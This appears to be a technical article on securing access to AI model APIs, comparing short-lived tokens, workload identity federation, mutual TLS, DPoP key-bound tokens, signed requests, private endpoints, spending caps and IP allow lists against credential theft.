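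Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported that one of the Russian passport holders who lost an account was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, the ID check blocked someone whom an address check would have correctly placed in New Zealand. By November 12, Anthropic had not published how many people it had checked or how many accounts it had closed as a result.

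## What authenticates a caller better than its network address?

In its 2020 guide *Zero Trust Architecture*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote, "Network location alone does not imply trust." A request from a company's own network therefore has to pass the same checks as one from anywhere else. NIST compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted throughout the terminal. It recommends putting checks as close as possible to what they protect and giving each caller only the access it needs.

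A model endpoint already checks an API key with every request, but anyone who copies an ordinary key can pass that check. Other credentials are harder to copy, or they expire quickly.

### Credentials that expire

Amazon Bedrock has two kinds of API key. A program generates a short-term key from its current AWS session credentials, and the key lasts at most 12 hours. A long-term key belongs to an IAM user and can last much longer. In September 2025, AWS gave administrators a way to allow or deny requests by key type (AWS, 2025).

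A company can now ban long-term keys with a policy that denies requests when `bedrock:bearerTokenType` is `LONG_TERM`. AWS's *Control permissions for generating and using Amazon Bedrock API keys* warns that Bedrock has a second endpoint, Mantle, with its own version of this setting. If the policy covers only one endpoint, long-term keys still work at the other. A company that isn't ready for a ban can limit how long new keys last, for example to 90 days.

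OpenAI and Anthropic offer workload identity federation, which lets a program use an identity it already has instead of a stored API key. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* gives an example with GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs on a company's code:

1. An administrator registers GitHub as an identity provider and writes a rule about which GitHub jobs may act as which OpenAI service account.
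2. When a job runs, it gets a signed identity token from GitHub that includes the names of its code repository and branch.
3. The job sends this token to OpenAI, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the details with the rule.
4. If they match, OpenAI returns an access token, which the job then uses in place of an API key.

The rule needs to be written carefully. In OpenAI's example, the condition `repo:my-org/my-repo:*` would by itself let anyone who could run a job on any branch of the repository, even an experimental one, get a token. Another condition therefore limits access to the main branch.

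OpenAI's access tokens last for at most one hour, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity token exchange*. Anthropic made its version generally available in June 2026. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* gives the lifetime of an access token as the smaller of two numbers, but never less than 60 seconds:

- the lifetime set in the customer's rule, which can be from 60 to 86,400 seconds and is 3,600 by default
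- twice the time left on the identity token

Under the default rule, an identity token with ten minutes left produces an access token that lasts 20 minutes. By default, Anthropic also accepts each identity token only once if it contains a unique identifier, so a thief who copies one after the program has used it can't exchange it.

The access token is still a bearer token, so a stolen copy works until it expires. A token stolen at a random point in its life has, on average, half that life left. At 440 requests a minute, the speed of the thief in Read and McCarthy's October case, that would allow about 13,000 requests with a one-hour token and about 160,000 with a 12-hour key. That thief waited four days after the first test before using the keys heavily. A short-lived credential would have expired by then, although a thief who still had access to the vendor's systems could have copied a new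 one. Expiry would not have stopped the script in hrbrmstr's experiment, which called a model ten seconds after the theft.

Anthropic warns that federation is only as strong as the identity provider that signs the tokens. An attacker who can make that provider issue false tokens doesn't need to steal anything from the program.

An outage of the identity provider can also stop the program. Anthropic's client software first tries to renew an access token 120 seconds before it expires, and reports an error if renewal still fails 30 seconds before expiry, so an outage that covers those 90 seconds will interrupt the service.

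If a program's settings still contain an Anthropic API key during the move to federation, the client software uses that key and ignores the federation settings. The program appears to work, but it still depends on a permanent secret. Anthropic recommends checking which credential the program uses, removing the old key from its settings and then deleting the key from the account.

### Certificates on both sides

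In an ordinary TLS connection, only the endpoint has to present a certificate, a signed document that links a name to a public key. Mutual TLS requires one from the caller as well:

1. The endpoint asks for the caller's certificate while the two are setting up the connection.
2. The caller sends the certificate and signs the messages exchanged so far with the matching private key.
3. The endpoint checks the signature and makes sure that the certificate comes from an authority the customer has registered.
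4. The caller sends its API key or access token over the connection, and the endpoint checks that too.

The private key never leaves the caller's machine. Because the signed messages include random values from both sides, a thief can't reuse the signature on another connection. The thief needs the private key as well as the API key.

OpenAI customers can turn on mutual TLS for one project or the whole organisation, according to OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*. They have to send requests to a different host name, and they can add a filter that accepts only certificates with certain names. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes a similar feature for enterprise customers, who have to ask xAI to enable it. xAI returns error 403 for a bad certificate and 401 for a bad API key, so a developer can tell which one to fix.

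Replacing a stolen private key can be awkward because OpenAI doesn't check the lists of revoked certificates that certificate authorities normally publish. A customer can block a stolen certificate by deactivating the authority that issued it, but this also cuts off every other program with a certificate from that authority. The name filter can exclude only the affected program, but it will also exclude the replacement certificate if that has the same name. Certificates that last only a few days reduce this problem, since OpenAI refuses them once they expire.

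Mutual TLS also conflicts with proxies that decrypt traffic, such as the ones that enforce Anthropic's Tenant Restrictions. The proxy opens its own connection to the provider and can't authenticate it with a key that only the program has. The company has to either let this traffic bypass the proxy or give the proxy a certificate, which leaves the provider unable to tell apart the programs behind it.

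A provider can go further and tie each access token to one certificate. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, defines how. The server that issues the token puts a hash of the caller's certificate in it. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the certificate, and making a different certificate with the same hash is practically impossible. The endpoint hashes the certificate on the current connection and must return error 401 if the two hashes differ.

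OpenAI doesn't bind access tokens to certificates. A program can exchange its certificate for an access token, but OpenAI's *Configure workload identity federation with X.509 certificates* explains that OpenAI then checks the token and the certificate separately, so the token works with any certificate that meets the customer's rules. Suppose a company's payroll program and its support bot both have accepted certificates. Someone who controls the support bot and copies a token from the payroll program could use that token with the bot's certificate. This would fail if the token were bound to the payroll program's certificate.

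Binding tokens to certificates also has drawbacks. When a program renews its certificate, its existing tokens stop working and it has to request new ones. If a load balancer handles the TLS connection, it must pass the certificate's details securely to the server behind it, and Campbell and colleagues leave the method to the operator. If the server reads those details from a header that callers can set, a caller could forge them, just as it could forge an address header.

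### How a key-bound token defeats a thief

Another standard ties a token to a key without using certificates. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, have the caller attach a small signed message, called a proof, to every request. The full exchange works like this:

1. The program creates a private key and a matching public key, *P*.
2. It asks the authorisation server, which issues tokens, for an access token. With the request it sends *P* and a proof signed with the private key.
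3. The server checks the signature, computes the hash *h* = SHA-256(*P*) and puts *h* in the token. In the standard's example, this hash begins with `0ZcOCORZ` and the token expires an hour after the request.
4. Two seconds later, the program calls the API. It sends the token and a new proof that contains *P*, the HTTP method, the address of the resource, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
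5. The endpoint uses *P* to check the signature on the proof, then hashes *P* and compares the result with *h*. It also checks the other details against the request.

Now suppose a thief copies the token from a log. The thief has several options, and most of them fail:

| What the thief sends | Result |
|---|---|
| The token alone | Refusal, because there is no proof |
| The token and a proof made with the thief's own key pair | Error 401, because the hash of the thief's public key isn't *h* |
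| The token and a proof that contains *P* but has the thief's signature | Refusal, because the signature doesn't match *P* |
| The token, edited to contain the hash of the thief's public key | Refusal, because the edit breaks the authorisation server's signature on the token |
| The token and a proof copied from a real request | May succeed for a short time |

The last option works only if the thief has captured a whole request. The copied proof is valid for one HTTP method and one URL, and Fett and colleagues recommend accepting it for only seconds or minutes. An endpoint can also store the identifier of each proof and reject any it has already received. This is difficult when requests are spread across many servers that don't share their records.

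That difficulty matters more than usual for a model API, because programs send nearly all their questions to the same address with the same method, and the proof doesn't cover the request body, which contains the question. If the endpoint doesn't track identifiers, a thief could attach a copied proof that is still fresh to a different question.

The endpoint must also require proof that the caller holds the key. Fett and colleagues expect that a server that doesn't support the method would probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. If a provider upgraded only some of its servers, a thief could therefore still use a stolen token on the others.

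Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has adopted this method for the access tokens in their federation guides. OpenAI says so directly, and Anthropic's sample request sends the token in an `Authorization: Bearer` header with no proof attached. OpenAI's closest option is mutual TLS, because someone who copies a token still needs an accepted private key to use it.

### Signing the request

A caller can also sign the request, including the question. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024) defines a standard way to sign chosen parts of an HTTP message. If the caller puts a hash of the body in a header and signs that header, the server can detect any change to the question.

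AWS has used its own system, Signature Version 4, for years. An AWS access key has an identifier and a secret. The calling program uses the secret to derive a signing key specific to the date, AWS region and service. It then uses this key to compute a code from the request's method, address, selected headers and a hash of the body. It sends the code and the identifier, but never the secret. AWS has the secret too, so it can repeat the calculation and compare the results. The request also contains the time, and AWS refuses it if it arrives too late.

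Someone who reads a signed request in a log can't reuse its signature for a different request. But a thief who copies the secret key can sign requests as well as the owner can. The thousands of leaked credentials that Truffle Security tested were AWS access keys, which are used to sign requests, and so were the credentials in hrbrmstr's decoy files. In those cases the secret was in a file or in public code.

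The private keys used in mutual TLS and in Fett and colleagues' method can also be stolen. If a program keeps its private key in the same folder as its token, a thief who copies the folder gets both. The key is much better protected in a security module, a device or service that signs messages on request but doesn't reveal the key. This costs more and makes it harder to move the program to another machine.

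Bedrock accepts API keys as well as signed requests. API keys are easier to use because the developer only has to add a header, but each request contains the secret.

### Private endpoints

A private endpoint identifies the connection that a request came through. On AWS, a company creates the endpoint inside its own virtual network, and its servers can then reach Bedrock without public IP addresses. A stranger who inherits one of the company's old public addresses therefore gains nothing. To use the connection, a thief has to get into the company's network.

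AWS allows full access to Bedrock through the endpoint unless the customer attaches a narrower policy. Creating an endpoint also doesn't stop someone from using a copied key over the public internet. To prevent that, the customer also needs a rule that uses one of the AWS condition keys for private networks to deny requests that don't come through its endpoint.

OpenAI's *Private Link* describes a similar connection for customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud. Customers request access by giving OpenAI their Azure subscription IDs, and OpenAI approves those subscriptions for particular regions. Programs on AWS or Google Cloud must send their traffic through Azure to use the connection. If a region fails, the customer's own systems have to switch to another one. OpenAI recommends its public endpoints, which are simpler to run, for customers who don't need a private network.

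Private Link changes only the network path, so requests still need a normal credential. It can't be combined with OpenAI's IP allow list or with mutual TLS, which is a serious drawback if the main worry is a stolen key. The allow list would have been the obvious way to stop the key from being used elsewhere, and OpenAI doesn't describe a setting that makes a key work only through Private Link. A customer should ask OpenAI what happens when someone sends the same key to the public endpoint.

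### Four threats and four controls

The table covers each control on its own. It assumes that the private key for a key-bound token is in a security module, and that the company has blocked the use of its credentials outside the private endpoint.

| Threat | Allow list | Short-lived token | Key-bound token | Private endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the credential and uses it from an outside network | Stops it | Stops it after expiry | Stops it | Stops it |
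| The thief also has a reused address that is still registered | Doesn't stop it | Stops it after expiry | Stops it | Stops it |
| An employee copies the credential and uses it in the office | Stops it only if the office has a separate, unregistered address | Stops it after expiry | Stops it | Stops it only if the office can't reach the endpoint |
| An attacker controls an authorised server | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |

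An attacker who controls a server already has its registered address and its place on the private network. The attacker can request a new token from the identity provider whenever the old one expires, just as the real program does. If the private key is in a security module, the attacker can't copy it but can still use the module to sign. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that hostile code running inside the client can make valid proofs for as long as the client is online, and can send them to another machine for use there.

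An employee who is allowed to use the server can do the same. Fett and colleagues describe a bank employee who creates proofs with future dates on a bank computer and copies them to another machine, away from the bank's audit controls. An endpoint can prevent this by requiring each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value that the endpoint supplied. The caller may then have to send a request twice, first to learn the value and then to use it.

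The stronger methods do help after the company regains control of the server. An attacker who has copied a permanent API key can keep using it until someone revokes it, whereas a copied one-hour token expires within the hour. A key in a security module stays in the module, so the attacker can't use it after being removed from the server.

### Spending caps and usage records

Even while an attacker controls the server, the company can limit the attacker's spending. Suppose a support bot normally costs $200 a day, and its owner sets a monthly cap of $12,000, twice the usual bill. An attacker who takes over on the first of the month could spend nearly all of that in one night. A daily cap of $400 allows the same total over 30 days, but limits the first day's loss to $400.

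The cap applies to the bot too, so an attacker can use up the day's budget in a few minutes and leave customers without support until midnight. A higher cap makes this less likely but allows a larger loss, so the owner has to decide which would be worse. The owner should also find out whether the provider refuses requests at the cap or only sends a warning, and how quickly it counts spending. A cap based on figures three hours old would have done little in CrowdStrike's case, where the attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

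A limit on requests per minute acts sooner. If the bot rarely sends more than 200 requests a minute, a limit of 300 would let through at most 600 in those two minutes. At Anthropic, a token from workload identity federation has the rate limits of the workspace it belongs to, so putting the bot in its own workspace allows a tight limit that doesn't slow other programs.

Separate identities also make usage records more informative. If ten programs share a key, a sudden rise in one program's requests can go unnoticed in the total. According to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026), customers can give each program its own service account, and Anthropic's audit logs record every token exchange and request under that account. If an attacker is on the right server, the address will look normal, so a reviewer has to look for other changes, such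 as a switch to a more expensive model or heavy use at night.

A patient attacker could add a few dozen requests a day without reaching a cap or noticeably changing the totals. Those requests wouldn't cost much, but they could still do harm if the server can give the model confidential documents to read, and a spending limit doesn't prevent that.

### The case for keeping an allow list too

An allow list is most useful with credentials that a thief can copy and use straight away. OpenAI applies the customer's list to access tokens from workload identity federation as well as to API keys. A thief who tries a copied one-hour token from a rented server will fail, even if the token has 50 minutes left.

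The two controls also tend to fail for different reasons. An administrator might write a federation rule that is too broad and gives tokens to the wrong jobs, or forget an old API key in a program's settings. The list still blocks anyone who uses those credentials from outside the registered ranges. A refused request with a valid credential also suggests to the owner that the credential has leaked, a warning that an expired token doesn't give.

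Checking a server's fixed egress address against a registered list takes little effort and requires no change to the program. Mutual TLS and signed requests may require new client software, which an old program that nobody wants to modify may not get. NIST expects most organisations to combine zero-trust methods with network boundaries, and it mentions a caller's location as a factor that can affect confidence in a request.

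The argument for an address list is weaker for jobs on GitHub's own machines, whose many addresses change and are shared with other customers' jobs. An exact federation rule and a short token lifetime suit those jobs better. A list also adds less to a key-bound token whose private key can't be copied, because a thief has to send requests through the authorised server, whose address is already on the list.
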